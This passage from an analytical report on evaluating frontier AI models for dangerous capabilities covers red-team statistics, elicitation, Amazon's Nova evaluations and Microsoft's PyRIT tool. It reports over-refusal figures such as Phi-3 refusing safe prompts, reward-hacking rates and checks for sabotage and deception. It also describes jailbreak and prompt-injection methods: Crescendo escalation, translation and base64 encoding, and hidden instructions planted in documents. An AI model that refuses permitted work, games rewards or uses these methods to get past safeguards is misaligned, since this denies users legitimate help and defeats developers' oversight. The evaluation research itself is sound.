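The mathematics is sound and, as Kaur acknowledges, mostly old. Kaur says that a clean run is stronger evidence than a single failure when the harm rate is above a calculable threshold, about 0.13% for a 520-prompt test. At a rate of 1%, the clean run is 1.4 times as strong. This is easy to misread as meaning that a good enough record could outweigh a discovered failure.

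If the worrying failure rate is 1%, however, the worrying hypothesis predicts about five failures in 520 prompts, and the acceptable one predicts between two and three. Exactly one failure therefore favours the acceptable hypothesis, and a clean run favours it more strongly. By Kaur's own formula, one failure is evidence for the worrying hypothesis only when the worrying rate is below about 0.27%. A clean run is more reassuring than a single failure is alarming only when that rate is between 0.13% and 0.27%.

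The choice of hypotheses matters even more. Testing whether one model fails half as often as another makes sense for a chatbot that is occasionally abusive. For biological weapons, the developer wants to know whether the model can produce a working design at all, because halving the failure rate may do little to stop an attacker who can keep asking.

Kaur treats that question separately and overstates the case in saying that a clean run provides almost no evidence about it, however many prompts are used. Suppose that any model with the ability would succeed in 2% of attempts, as in the hacking example. Such a model would have only a 13% chance of failing 100 times in a row, so 100 straight failures would be fairly good evidence that a model lacks the ability. But nobody knows the actual success rate. A capable model might succeed in 2% of attempts with one prompt, never with another, and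 most of the time with the right tools.

So the value of a failed search depends on how likely the search was to succeed if there was something to find. Kaur extends the formula to cover this. Suppose a testing campaign would succeed 90% of the time against a dangerous model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one. One failure would then cut the odds that the model is dangerous to a ninth of what they were. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to lower the odds as much, if the worrying harm rate were 0.1%. But if the campaign would also succeed 85% of the time against an acceptable model, its failure would mean very little. Kaur made up these rates as illustrations, and a laboratory would have to measure its own.

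A capability evaluation could include a positive control, which means running the same procedure on a model that definitely has the ability and recording how often the procedure reveals it. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never publish the resulting rate. Product red teams regularly report attack success rates, but these alone don't show whether an attack distinguishes dangerous models from acceptable ones. A product red team that moved into capability evaluation would need to add controls.

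Red-teaming for dangerous capabilities would also need to count trials differently. An expert who sends a model 100 messages, adjusting each in light of the last reply, has run one trial, not 100. For a second trial, someone, preferably a different person, has to start again from the beginning. Even then, testers who learned their techniques from the same colleagues might all miss the same thing.

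These calculations help only if the test prompts resemble the ones that matter. Kaur compared AdvBench and another collection, HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from users of public chatbots. On a measure of textual similarity, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. This might be a serious problem for estimating what ordinary users experience, but it doesn't show that the prompts are unlike those of real attackers, because Kaur knew of no large public collection of attack traffic to compare them with.

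### Microsoft's first screen for dangerous capabilities

Under its Frontier Governance Framework, Microsoft first tests its most advanced models on general-purpose benchmarks to decide which ones need a full dangerous-capability assessment. It doesn't use its AI red team's findings for this decision, even though the team is one of the most experienced in the industry. The benchmarks cover general reasoning, scientific and mathematical reasoning, reasoning over long texts, spatial understanding, planning and tool use, and advanced software engineering.

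Microsoft describes these abilities as precursors to the dangerous ones and says that the benchmarks are currently the most useful early indicator. It screens models to get early warning and to reserve the deeper assessment for those that warrant it, since it also builds many models for speed and efficiency. It runs the screen during pre-training (the first stage of training, on large amounts of data), after pre-training, after later training and before release. It repeats the screen at least every six months for models within the framework's scope.

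The framework doesn't compare this approach with using red-team findings, but those findings would make a poor screen. During pre-training there is no finished product to attack, and there may be no refusal training to get around. A jailbreak found later would mainly reveal a weakness in the safeguards, and a very capable model and a mediocre one might share that weakness. Each red-team operation also has its own targets and methods, so Microsoft couldn't easily compare the results to tell whether one model was much more capable than its predecessor.

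A benchmark must meet three conditions to be used in the screen. It must be hard enough that the best models typically score below 70%. It must measure an advanced general ability, such as mathematical reasoning, rather than an application, such as predicting financial markets. It must also have enough prompts to allow for randomness in the model's answers. The red team asked for 50 pictures of each scene for much the same reason.

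The screen is more useful for ruling out dangerous capabilities than for confirming them. A model that is bad at planning, software and science is unlikely to run a sophisticated cyberattack by itself, so a low score is a reason to stop testing, while a high score shows only that the model needs a closer look. A low score could still mislead if a developer had trained the model narrowly on, say, virology, because its general reasoning might remain unremarkable. Microsoft says it intends to test dangerous capabilities more directly as evaluations mature.

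### Whether one score predicts another

If a model's results on product tests predicted its dangerous capabilities, evaluators could save a lot of work. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) studied a related question in *Safetywashing*, using an earlier generation of models. They combined each of 26 chat models' scores on a dozen ability benchmarks into a single number, using principal component analysis to find the one dimension along which the models differed most. That dimension accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then ranked the models by this number and by their scores on various safety benchmarks, and calculated how closely the rankings agreed.

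Scores on many of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with general ability. The correlation was 78.7% for MT-Bench, on which AI judges grade a model's conversations, and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the answer they prefer. Both tests were about as closely correlated with general ability as ability benchmarks were with one another (67.5% on average), although they were known as measures of alignment with human preferences. Ren and colleagues also found that intuition did not reliably predict which safety benchmarks would correlate closely with general ability.

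This doesn't show that developers can infer dangerous capabilities from a safety score. The models ranged from one with half a billion parameters to some of the largest open models of the time, and almost any test will distinguish models that far apart in size. Frontier models may differ much less in general ability and much more in how their developers trained them. Where a safety score rises with ability, a better score could accompany greater danger, because a more capable model can do more harm when misused.

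A developer can also deliberately change the relationship between what a model refuses and what it knows. *Fortress*, a benchmark from Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, measures how readily a model gives harmful answers. It contains more than 1,000 adversarial prompts, some about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, and pairs each with a harmless prompt to test whether the model refuses too much. Other benchmarks in the same field test what a model knows. A developer could greatly improve a model's Fortress score by training it to refuse more of the harmful requests, without changing what the model knows.

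Gray Swan's tracker should allow a more up-to-date comparison, since its 17 benchmarks cover problems as different as ideological bias, prompt injection and reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. iAfrica reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of reward hacking, at 0.8% across 25 scenarios, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had 62.8%. Two other Google models, Gemini 4 Argon and 4 Carbon, performed best on prompt injection. Fakti.bg, a Bulgarian news site, concludes from the published figures that a model's performance can vary significantly with the type of test.

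These figures can't establish that, though it may well be true. The Google model that did so badly on reward hacking isn't one of the two that did so well on prompt injection, so the difference could come from the models. Nvidia and Moonshot had models near the bottom on both tests, which hints at the opposite pattern. A proper comparison would need the same models' scores on every test. It would also need a separate measure of dangerous capabilities, because resisting an attacker's instructions and declining to cheat are behaviours rather than capabilities.

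### What capability evaluators can learn from measuring bias

Bullwinkel and colleagues explain why bias and other responsible-AI harms are harder to measure than ordinary security flaws. After testers find a prompt that produces a harmful response, they may not know how likely it is to do so again, and they have little insight into why it worked or what other prompts would work. They also need a detailed policy on what counts as harmful, because people disagree. Capability evaluators face versions of all these problems, and people who have measured bias carefully have already had to think about them.

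Testers have to begin by defining what they are measuring, which social scientists call the construct. If 45 of 50 generated pictures of bosses show men, a tester could compare that with an even split or with the proportion of men among real bosses. The same pictures might be heavily biased by one standard and only slightly by the other. Testers also have to define "meaningful uplift" before they can measure it. If a developer gives a model a multiple-choice quiz on virology and reports a result about building weapons, it is claiming something the quiz didn't measure, however precise the score.

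Palia and colleagues propose a written record to prevent that sort of slippage. A team using it starts with the decision it has to make and the exact claim that the decision depends on. It then states which version of the system it tested, what the evidence supports, what remains unknown and who accepted the remaining risk. Palia and colleagues designed the record for products, but it would suit a decision to release a frontier model just as well. They warn that filling it in can't make an unsuitable test valid.

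Sampling needs similar care, because responses to the same prompt tend to resemble one another. Suppose testers write 20 prompts and generate 50 pictures for each, which gives them 1,000 pictures of only 20 scenes. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of responses by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of responses per prompt and *ρ* is the correlation between them. With a modest correlation of 0.1, the 1,000 pictures carry about as much information as 170 independent ones.

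Developers don't always report enough for readers to make the correction. Kaur's example is the document Anthropic published with Claude 2, which says the model gave a response worse than a standard refusal on four of 328 test prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but didn't say how many of those were harmful. Readers therefore know how many of the prompts could produce a harmful response, but can't calculate how often a user would have received one. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities should likewise report both the number of tasks a model can ever solve and the share of its attempts that succeed.

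Bias researchers usually ask more than one person to label the same material and check how often they agree. The raw agreement rate can make the labels look more reliable than they are. If two people each label the boss as a man in 90% of a set of pictures, they would agree on 82% of the pictures even if they labelled them at random. Agreement of 90% would then be less than halfway from chance to perfect agreement. The problem is worse when successes are rare. Two graders who each reject 98% of a model's laboratory protocols would agree about 96% of the time by chance, so a high rate of agreement would be very weak evidence that either of them can recognise a protocol that works.

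## Separating refusal from inability

Models often refuse to write a laboratory protocol, and a refusal gives graders no evidence about whether the protocol would have worked. Product red teams usually welcome a refusal, so testers who move to capability evaluation have to learn to treat it as missing evidence.

### Willing or unwilling, able or unable

Someone gets harmful help from a model only if the model is both willing to answer and able to answer well. There are four possible combinations:

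| The model is | What the tester sees | Product test | Capability evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willing and able | Useful help with something harmful | Serious failure | The model has the ability |
| Willing but unable | An attempt that doesn't work | Failure, though often a minor one | Some evidence that the model lacks the ability |
| Unwilling but able | A refusal | Success | No evidence about ability |
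| Unwilling and unable | A refusal | Success | No evidence about ability |

A refusal looks the same whether or not the model could have answered. This usually doesn't matter to a product team, since the customer gets nothing harmful either way. But a capability evaluator needs to know whether the model could have answered, because an attacker may get around a refusal but can't easily give a model knowledge it lacks. The Frontier Model Forum points out that ordinary safety training masks abilities that even attackers with few resources can reach through jailbreaks or basic fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples).

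Evaluators should record a refusal as missing data, because it doesn't show whether the model can do the task. Counting it as a wrong answer could make the model seem less capable than it is.

The chance of getting useful help from a model is the product of two probabilities:

P(useful answer) = P(model answers) × P(answer is useful | model answers)

Suppose a cautious model refuses 80% of a set of dangerous questions and answers the rest correctly, while an ignorant model answers every question and gets 20% right. Both score 20%. A jailbreak might get the cautious model to answer most of the remaining questions correctly, but it would barely raise the ignorant model's score.

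Scoring only the questions each model answers would distinguish these two models, but this is an incomplete solution because models don't refuse at random. If a model mostly refuses the most dangerous questions, its score on the others may be a poor guide to how well it could answer the ones it refused.

The lowest CBRN level in Microsoft's framework includes a model that doesn't respond to questions about weapons. This wording makes sense for the rating after safeguards, since refusal training is a safeguard. In the rating before safeguards, evaluators could mistake a refusal for inability unless they had already done the elicitation that Microsoft requires elsewhere in the framework.

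### Bringing out a model's best performance

That requirement applies to any model that gets Microsoft's full assessment. Evaluators must make "concerted efforts" to find out what the model can do. The techniques Microsoft names are fine-tuning the model on the capability being tested, optimising the prompts, having several copies of the model work together, and connecting it to whichever tools help most.

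Elicitation usually starts with removing refusals. A developer can do this by using a helpful-only model, which the Frontier Model Forum calls a "low-refusal" model. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) shows how much difference this can make. SecureBio, an outside biosecurity group, tested GPT-5's reasoning model on long biology tasks, some of which required it to work as an agent, taking a series of actions with tools. The version with safeguards refused every prompt.

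The helpful-only version scored 0.975 out of 1 on one design task but only 0.15 on a laboratory automation task, below the human baseline of 0.22. Testers limited to the version with safeguards would have seen only refusals on both tasks. Similarly, when Microsoft's red team reported that GPT-5 typically refused explicit requests for working attack code, the finding concerned the model's willingness to write it.

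A helpful-only version of a model doesn't always score higher than the version with safeguards. SecureBio also used question-and-answer tests on which models rarely or never refused. The helpful-only version scored 37.7% on a virology test and 42.9% on a test about human pathogens, while the version with safeguards scored 41.4% and 53.7%. The two scored about the same on a molecular biology test. The versions were from about two weeks apart, and the extra training may have made the helpful-only one less accurate. Evaluators who want to measure a model's maximum capability should run both versions and take the higher score on each test.

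The next step is prompting. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five of Anthropic's Claude models on multiple-choice science tests. It compared their scores under the best prompt that encouraged reasoning before answering with their scores under a prompt that simply asked for the answer, and averaged the difference across the models.

| Test | Subject | Gain in accuracy (percentage points) |
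|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology part | Knowledge related to biological weapons | 1 |
| ProtocolQA | Errors in laboratory protocols | 7 |
| VCT, text-only part | Problems in virology experiments | 7 |
| CloningScenarios | DNA cloning problems | 17 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 25 |

Picking the best of several prompts slightly inflates these figures. Still, reasoning greatly improved results when the model had to work something out, and made almost no difference when it mainly had to recall a fact. A tester who asks hard questions without prompting the model to reason first could badly underestimate it, and a good result on a recall test wouldn't reveal the mistake.

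Expertise with a model doesn't guarantee good elicitation either. Zhu and his co-authors all work at Anthropic, but under their standard set-up Claude Opus 4.6 scored well below Anthropic's published results for it. They noticed because they could compare the two, and they added runs that allowed the model as much reasoning as possible. The first people to evaluate a new model have no published results to compare with.

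Evaluators then add tools and scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it plan, run commands and react to the results. For hacking tests, OpenAI gives its models a Linux computer with common attack tools installed. New tools can also make a test result outdated. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a model could fail a test with today's tools and pass it with later ones.

Repeated attempts can raise a score without any change to the model. OpenAI ran each hacking challenge 16 times and reported a measure called pass@12, the chance that at least one of 12 attempts succeeds. The usual estimate, when *c* of *n* attempts succeeded and the attacker gets *k* attempts, is

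pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*. If a model solved a challenge once in 16 attempts, its average success rate would be about 6%, but its pass@12 would be 75%. The higher figure is the relevant one for an attacker who can recognise and discard the failures.

Fine-tuning a model on the dangerous task itself goes further than training it not to refuse, because it can also improve the model's performance. In Microsoft's wording, this is an alternative to prompting and scaffolding, so evaluators could apparently meet the requirement without any fine-tuning. Testing without fine-tuning might be enough if the threat is an amateur with a chatbot subscription, but it would be a poor test of what a government programme could do with a stolen copy of the model.

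How much effort is enough therefore depends on the attacker. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes adversaries who might have the resources to remove a model's safety restrictions from those who rely on common jailbreaks and readily available tools. It also advises evaluators to find out why a model failed. The cause may be a badly configured tool, which is easy to fix, a limitation that would stop some attackers but not others, or a real gap in the model's ability. Since users often find better techniques soon after a release, the Forum suggests leaving a safety margin or giving results an expiry date.

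Developers may be able to use their experience with earlier models to estimate the gain, but the Forum thinks this works only when the new model is a small improvement. If it is much more capable, they have to run the experiments again.

OpenAI says that even after this work, its results are a lower bound on what its models can do. More prompting or fine-tuning, longer runs, or different scaffolding could bring out abilities that neither its own testers nor its outside partners saw.

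A lower bound on a model's capability makes it hard to establish that the model is below a threshold. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5's reasoning model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but thought it was close to being able to. The company still treated the model as High capability and turned on the corresponding safeguards, partly to prepare for later updates that might be more capable.

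### How good jailbroken answers are

A product red team without a helpful-only model could try to get past refusals with jailbreaks. This sometimes works, but a jailbreak can also make the answers worse.

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, began with a published claim that translating forbidden questions into Scots Gaelic succeeded against GPT-4 43% of the time. When they tried to reproduce the result, the answers were mostly vacuous or incoherent. The model hadn't refused, but it hadn't provided anything an attacker could use. They built a benchmark called StrongREJECT, which scores willingness and quality separately and then combines them:

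score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. A refusal scores zero, and so does an answer that complies but has no specific or convincing content.

Souly and her co-authors compared several automated scoring methods with the judgements of five human labellers. A method that only searched for the wording of a refusal overrated the answers by 0.48 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The version of StrongREJECT that used a written rubric was off by about 0.01. A red team that counts every non-refusal as a success could therefore report a high success rate while getting almost nothing harmful out of the model.

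They then ran two experiments to find the cause. In one, they applied 37 jailbreaks to requests sent to Dolphin, a model whose developers had removed its safety training, and in the other, to harmless exam questions put to GPT-4o. Neither model had a reason to refuse, so any difference in the quality of the answers had to come from the jailbreak's effect on the model's performance. The jailbreaks that were best at overcoming refusals in other models tended to reduce performance the most. There were exceptions, including two methods in which one language model writes the attack on another.

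Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, found a way to measure the damage more exactly. Few people can tell whether a set of bomb instructions is correct, but anyone with an answer key can mark school mathematics. The researchers therefore made models refuse ordinary questions in mathematics and biology, used eight kinds of jailbreak to get past the refusals, and marked the answers. They defined the jailbreak tax as the share of the original accuracy that is lost:

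jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − accuracy of jailbroken answers) / original accuracy

For example, if a model originally got 90% of the questions right and only 45% of its jailbroken answers are right, the tax is 50%. The accuracy of the jailbroken answers excludes refusals, so failed jailbreaks don't count as wrong answers.

One version of the experiment triggered a model's existing safety training by rewriting math problems to be about bombs. The rewriting might have made the problems harder, so the experiment also included a version about unicorns and kept only the problems that the model could still solve in that version.

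The tax varied widely. Some jailbreaks barely reduced the model's performance, while others got past the refusals but reduced its accuracy in mathematics by up to 92%. Since the best jailbreaks recovered nearly all of the original performance, the training to refuse can't have removed much of the underlying ability.

Jailbreaks reduce accuracy less in newer models. Zhu and colleagues tried 28 jailbreaks on Claude models, many of them from experienced red-teamers who had attacked real safeguards. Claude Haiku 4.5, the least capable model they tested, lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when it could reason for as long as possible. The weaker models often couldn't read questions that a jailbreak had disguised, so they failed before they could attempt the biology. The strongest attack in the study reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only about 2%. Zhu and colleagues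 conclude that developers shouldn't rely on jailbreaks to make a model's answers less accurate.

That is sensible advice, although the main results come from multiple-choice tests of one company's models. Jailbreaks generally reduced performance more on tests that needed more reasoning. In a preliminary experiment with a longer, agentic task, a selection of jailbreaks reduced the performance of a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6 by an average of 40%. Many of the dangerous uses that evaluators worry about are more like that task than like multiple-choice questions.

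The number of jailbreaks a team finds is a poor measure of what a model can do. If a jailbroken model writes a bad protocol, the cause may be the model's lack of ability or the jailbreak itself, and it is hard to tell which without a helpful-only version for comparison. A good answer is more informative because, once an expert has confirmed it, it proves that the model has the ability, however the testers obtained it.

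### Amazon's evaluation of Nova Premier

Amazon is a good test of these distinctions because the staff who published its dangerous-capability results work in its responsible-AI organisation. Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* calls for specialised methods to evaluate severe risks, as a complement to the company's wider responsible-AI work. In its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* submission, Amazon describes general red-teaming for safety, security, privacy, fairness and accuracy, and says that specialised firms and academics help it evaluate risks from CBRN weapons.

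*Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of Amazon's most capable model at the time for help with CBRN weapons, offensive cyber operations and automated AI research. It concludes that the model was safe to release.

To test hacking, Krishna and his co-authors used 40 public capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player has to break into a system or program to find a hidden piece of text. They measured the share the model solved in a single response. This probably means one attempt rather than one message, because the model appears to have run several commands in a row on some challenges. Nova Premier knew more about security than its predecessor, Nova Pro, but solved no more of the challenges. They took this to mean that the extra knowledge hadn't made it more capable of real attacks.

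That is hard to accept given their own descriptions of the attempts. In one challenge, the model worked out how to get around a restriction in a Python program, but a content filter cut it off before it produced the final attack. In several others, it described a sound plan but stopped before carrying it out. For the cryptography puzzles, Krishna and colleagues thought this was likely "alignment-driven behavior rather than a gap in technical knowledge".

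If they are right, the challenges partly measured willingness, and the score can't show that the model's capacity for attacks hadn't grown. But they may be wrong, because rebuilding a damaged encryption key takes careful arithmetic, and a model that sketches the solution and then stops may be unable to finish. Rerunning the challenges without filters, using a helpful-only version and more than one attempt, would have helped settle this.

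Amazon's security staff also tried to get the model to write malware that would evade detection and to find unknown flaws in older versions of open-source software. Krishna and his co-authors report that the model deflected or filters intervened when conversations turned to advanced evasion techniques. They cite these "capable guardrails" to support their conclusion about the cyber threshold, but the finding doesn't establish whether the model could have written the malware. Their conclusion would be reasonable in a product evaluation, where a responsible-AI team would normally hope to find good guardrails.

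The biology test produced much better evidence about ability. Nemesys Insights, an outside firm, gave the model 120 prompts, half about synthetic biology and half about microbiology and delivery systems. Three experts scored each response from 0 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and safety. The test excluded any question that appeared word for word in a well-known public test, since the model might have seen it in training.

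The model refused 17% of the prompts outright, partly deflected another 18%, and answered the remaining 78 prompts directly. Those answers averaged 8.7 for accuracy, 6.6 for completeness, and 4.2 for safety, where lower is safer.

This was a poor result by the standards of a product test. The experts had marked 44 of the 78 prompts as ones the model definitely should not answer. Krishna and colleagues report a 61% failure rate, which implies about 72 such prompts in all. For a capability evaluation, the model's failure to refuse was convenient because it let the experts see that the answers were accurate.

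The missing answers still leave a wide range of possible average scores. Average accuracy across the whole set would be 5.7 if the 42 refused or deflected prompts had all scored zero, and 9.2 if they had all scored ten. For completeness, the range is 4.3 to 7.8. Neither extreme is likely, but the refusals weren't random either. By the same arithmetic, the model refused or deflected about 39% of the prompts that the experts most wanted it to refuse, and about 29% of the rest. Testing a helpful-only version would have narrowed the range considerably.

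Nemesys concluded that the model routinely showed a capability that was "necessary but not sufficient" to cross Amazon's biological threshold. Amazon defines that threshold as expert-level, interactive instruction that gives a non-expert enough help, beyond public tools and research, to reliably produce and deploy a weapon. Answering separate questions accurately falls far short of that. The study as published had no non-experts using the model and no comparison group, so it couldn't rule out a larger effect. Krishna and his co-authors call it a "limited exploratory analysis".

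The evidence on AI research is stronger. The team used RE-Bench, a set of engineering tasks in which a model repairs or improves machine-learning software. METR examined the records of six tasks and confirmed that each solution either didn't work or was much worse than a reference solution. It saw no sign that refusals were hiding an ability, and thought that better prompts or modest fine-tuning were unlikely to change the conclusion. A model is unlikely to refuse to fix a training program, so harmless tasks like these mostly avoid the problem that affected the hacking challenges. Nikolić and her co-authors used school mathematics for much the same reason.

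Amazon also ran 100 simulations in which several copies of the model worked on complex projects, and used other models to check whether the copies behaved safely. The checking models flagged 32.2% of the Nova Premier copies and 17.4% of the Nova Pro copies. Amazon's reviewers decided that none of the behaviour crossed a critical threshold. These scores measure how the model behaved, not how much research it could do.

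METR also looked at these simulations and found no sign of sabotage or strategic deception. But it noted that Amazon's filters had been active, and recommended repeating some of the tests with the safeguards disabled, partly in case the model had appeared less capable than it was.

### A defence of testing with the filters on

Krishna and his co-authors judged Nova Premier safe for release "under the current mitigation stack", meaning with its refusal training, content filters and monitoring in place. There is a reasonable case for testing it that way. Amazon describes all its Nova models as having built-in safety measures and guardrails, and if customers can reach a model only through Amazon's service, they will never use it without those protections.

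Product red teams make a similar argument for testing an application as people will use it. A helpful-only model may be able to write an attack, but if the filters reliably block that attack, the public faces little risk from it. A developer could also waste time and money by holding back a useful model because of something that only its own researchers can make it do.

This is a better argument for releasing the model than for saying it is below a capability threshold. Amazon's framework allows the company to release a model that exceeds a threshold if it has appropriate mitigations. A developer can therefore try to show that the model lacks the ability, or admit that it may have the ability and show that the safeguards hold. Testing without safeguards supports the claim of inability, but showing that the safeguards hold requires determined attempts to defeat them. A test with the filters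 on, in which nobody tries very hard to get past them, isn't good evidence for either claim.

Nova Premier's biology test gave some reason to doubt the safeguards, since the model answered more than half of the questions that experts thought it should definitely refuse. Amazon's defence also depends on the model staying behind the filters. A thief could copy the model without them, and Amazon might later loosen a filter that kept frustrating legitimate customers. A company that has tested a model only with its protections in place can't predict how much harm would follow if one failed.

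Microsoft deals with this sensibly by rating risk before and after safeguards are applied. The first rating shows how much depends on the safeguards, and the second shows whether they reduce the risk enough. A product red team has plenty of experience relevant to the second rating, but much less that applies to the first.

### What changed with Nova 2.0 Lite

Amazon's next published evaluation, *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026), describes a study by Nemesys of how much the model helped people plan CBRN attacks. The study had nearly 800 participants, whereas in the published part of the earlier work, three experts scored the model's answers. A study of people is much closer to what Amazon's threshold is about.

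Nemesys found that the model remained below the overall threshold but gave participants meaningful uplift on the scientific and technical parts of planning a radiological attack. Amazon responded by improving its filters and increasing its monitoring of the topic. That response is sensible, but it would be more convincing with a second study to check whether the new filters reduced the uplift. Krishna and his co-authors don't mention one.

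They also say that the results for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons confirmed "the effectiveness of our existing safety systems", which suggests that the safeguards were on during the study. If so, when a participant got little help, the model may have been unable to answer or may have refused. The study would then be good evidence about the risk from Amazon's service at the time, but weaker evidence about the model's capabilities. The published account doesn't include the amount of uplift in any field or the performance of participants without the model, so outsiders can't judge how close the model came to the threshold.

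The hacking tests improved too. Amazon ran the public challenges and also connected the model to an agent with its own Linux machine, which it tested on Hack The Box, a training service with realistic computer networks. Some of the challenges were private, so the model couldn't have seen the solutions in training. The team first let the agent work by itself, then gave it extra context about the scenario where it failed. They also tested it as an assistant to a human. This is a much more serious attempt at elicitation than collecting a single response, and it lets evaluators distinguish a model that can't do a task from one that needs a hint.

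For the knowledge tests in biology, chemistry and security, the team reported the model's best result across its low, medium and high reasoning settings. On the public hacking challenges, Nova 2.0 Lite did 7.5% better than Nova 1.0 Pro with guidance. If that means percentage points, it is three more challenges out of 40. Most of the improvement came on easy challenges. On Hack The Box, the team found only a marginal benefit in cloud security and no material help for a moderately skilled attacker trying to discover and exploit valuable new flaws.

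It is still sometimes unclear whether a model declined to do something or couldn't do it. When the model met access controls in one web challenge, Krishna and his co-authors described its behaviour as in line with "responsible security testing practices". They also observed that it often identified a weakness without turning it into a working attack, and took this pattern as a sign that its abilities naturally suited education and defence. It is equally plausible that the model wasn't skilled enough to finish. That would be more reassuring, because a jailbreak could overcome caution more easily than a lack of skill.

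METR again concluded that the model didn't cross the threshold for automating AI research. It relied mainly on results that Amazon supplied, including records of the RE-Bench attempts. METR said Amazon also provided information to help "rule out severe under-elicitation", which made METR more confident that the results didn't severely underestimate the risk.

METR's statement addresses the right problem, and an outside opinion on it is valuable. But it rules out only a severe shortfall, and a moderate one could matter for a model near a threshold. Krishna and colleagues don't say what the information was, or whether anyone had repeated the tests with the safeguards disabled, as METR had recommended for Nova Premier. They also don't mention a helpful-only version. Publishing which version the team tested, which filters were running and how many attempts the model had would reveal little to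 an attacker, and it would let readers judge how far a low score reflects a lack of ability.

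## Tools: prompt automation and agent test environments

Amazon's two main kinds of test on Nova 2.0 Lite needed different tools. The knowledge questions needed little more than software to send each question to the model and save the answer. The hacking agent needed a working Linux machine and a network to attack. Product red teams already have good software for sending questions and saving answers, and Microsoft's PyRIT is a well-documented example.

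### How PyRIT works

PyRIT began in 2022 as scripts that Microsoft used internally. It is now an open-source framework, and Microsoft designed its parts to be as interchangeable as possible. The parts are easiest to understand by following one test through them. Suppose a shop's chatbot has instructions that include a discount code and tell it to keep the code secret, and a tester wants to know whether a customer could get the chatbot to reveal it.

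The tester starts with a dataset of seed prompts, the basic requests that the software will send or vary. PyRIT comes with more than 50 datasets, including AdvBench and HarmBench, but none will have prompts about this shop, so the tester writes a few requests for the code.

In PyRIT, an attack is the component that runs a test from start to finish. The simplest attack sends each request once. In a multi-turn attack, a second language model plays the customer, using each reply to generate the next message. One such attack, Crescendo, starts with innocent questions and gradually escalates.

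Converters change a message before it is sent. They can translate it, rephrase it, encode it in base64 or lay it over an image, and the tester can chain several converters.

The target is whatever receives the message. Here it is the chatbot, but it could also be a website or a storage account. For example, to test an assistant that reads documents, a tester can put a document with hidden instructions into storage and then ask the assistant to summarise it.

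A scorer checks whether the reply achieves the attack's objective. A simple text search would find the discount code, unless the chatbot spelled it backwards or encoded it. Most harmful content has no fixed wording to search for, so testers often use another language model as the scorer. If the score shows that an attempt failed, a multi-turn attack can try again until it reaches its turn limit.

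Memory stores the messages, replies and scores so that the attack can continue a conversation and the tester can check what happened.

The main benefit of prompt automation is speed. In one exercise on a Copilot system, Microsoft's red team chose a category of harm, generated several thousand malicious prompts and scored the replies in hours instead of weeks.

At that scale, even a fairly accurate scorer can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that 30 out of 3,000 conversations contain harmful content, and that the scorer correctly judges 95% of both the harmful and the harmless ones. It would flag about 28 harmful conversations and about 149 harmless ones. Only about one in six flagged conversations would actually be harmful, so someone has to read the flagged conversations before reporting a success rate. Model graders are also less reliable in specialist fields.

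The safeguards of the model that plays the attacker can also hinder testing. *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026), from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, points out that many established models refuse to write adversarial prompts. Testers then have to get past the attacker's safeguards before they can test the target's. Bullwinkel and colleagues mention using uncensored versions of powerful models such as GPT-4 to jailbreak a target automatically.

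Much of this tooling exists to get past refusals, so it is of little use to a capability evaluator who has a helpful-only model. Using it could even make the results worse, since some jailbreaks reduce the accuracy of the model's answers. The evaluator would still want the parts that send questions in bulk and record the replies.

### Testing and repairing Phi-3

Microsoft used PyRIT in developing Phi-3, a family of language models released in 2024. Microsoft's report *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) describes the safety training as a "break-fix" cycle. The developers assembled safety data, trained the models on it, and ran benchmarks to choose versions for the red team to attack. They used the weaknesses that the benchmarks and the red team revealed to prepare the next round of training, and repeated the cycle several times.

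The red team worked independently of the people doing the safety training and imitated two kinds of user. A "low-skilled adversary" simply asked for harmful content, either in one message or in a longer conversation that GPT-4 conducted through PyRIT. An "intermediate adversary" used well-known jailbreaks and simple encodings, as well as longer conversations in which testers applied methods such as Crescendo by hand. The harms included phishing, hate speech, bias, violence and sexual content. Testers checked PyRIT's scores manually and corrected any errors.

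After several rounds, the models produced 75% less harmful content on average when given a set of the red team's prompts. The report warns that the percentages of harmful responses are inflated because the prompts came from people trying to make the models fail.

The final comparison may also have tested the models on problems they had practised. The developers created some of their training data specifically to fix what the red team had reported. If that data closely resembled the prompts in the comparison, part of the fall would show only that the models had learned to handle those prompts. Attacks that the developers had never seen would have been a better test.

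Training a model to refuse unsafe prompts can also make it refuse safe ones. On XSTest, a benchmark with 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones, the finished Phi-3-small refused 96.5% of the unsafe prompts but also 26.4% of the safe ones. Phi-3-medium refused 79% and 12.4%, respectively. Meta's Llama 3 did better than Phi-3-medium on both counts, refusing 81.5% of the unsafe prompts and only 2.4% of the safe ones.

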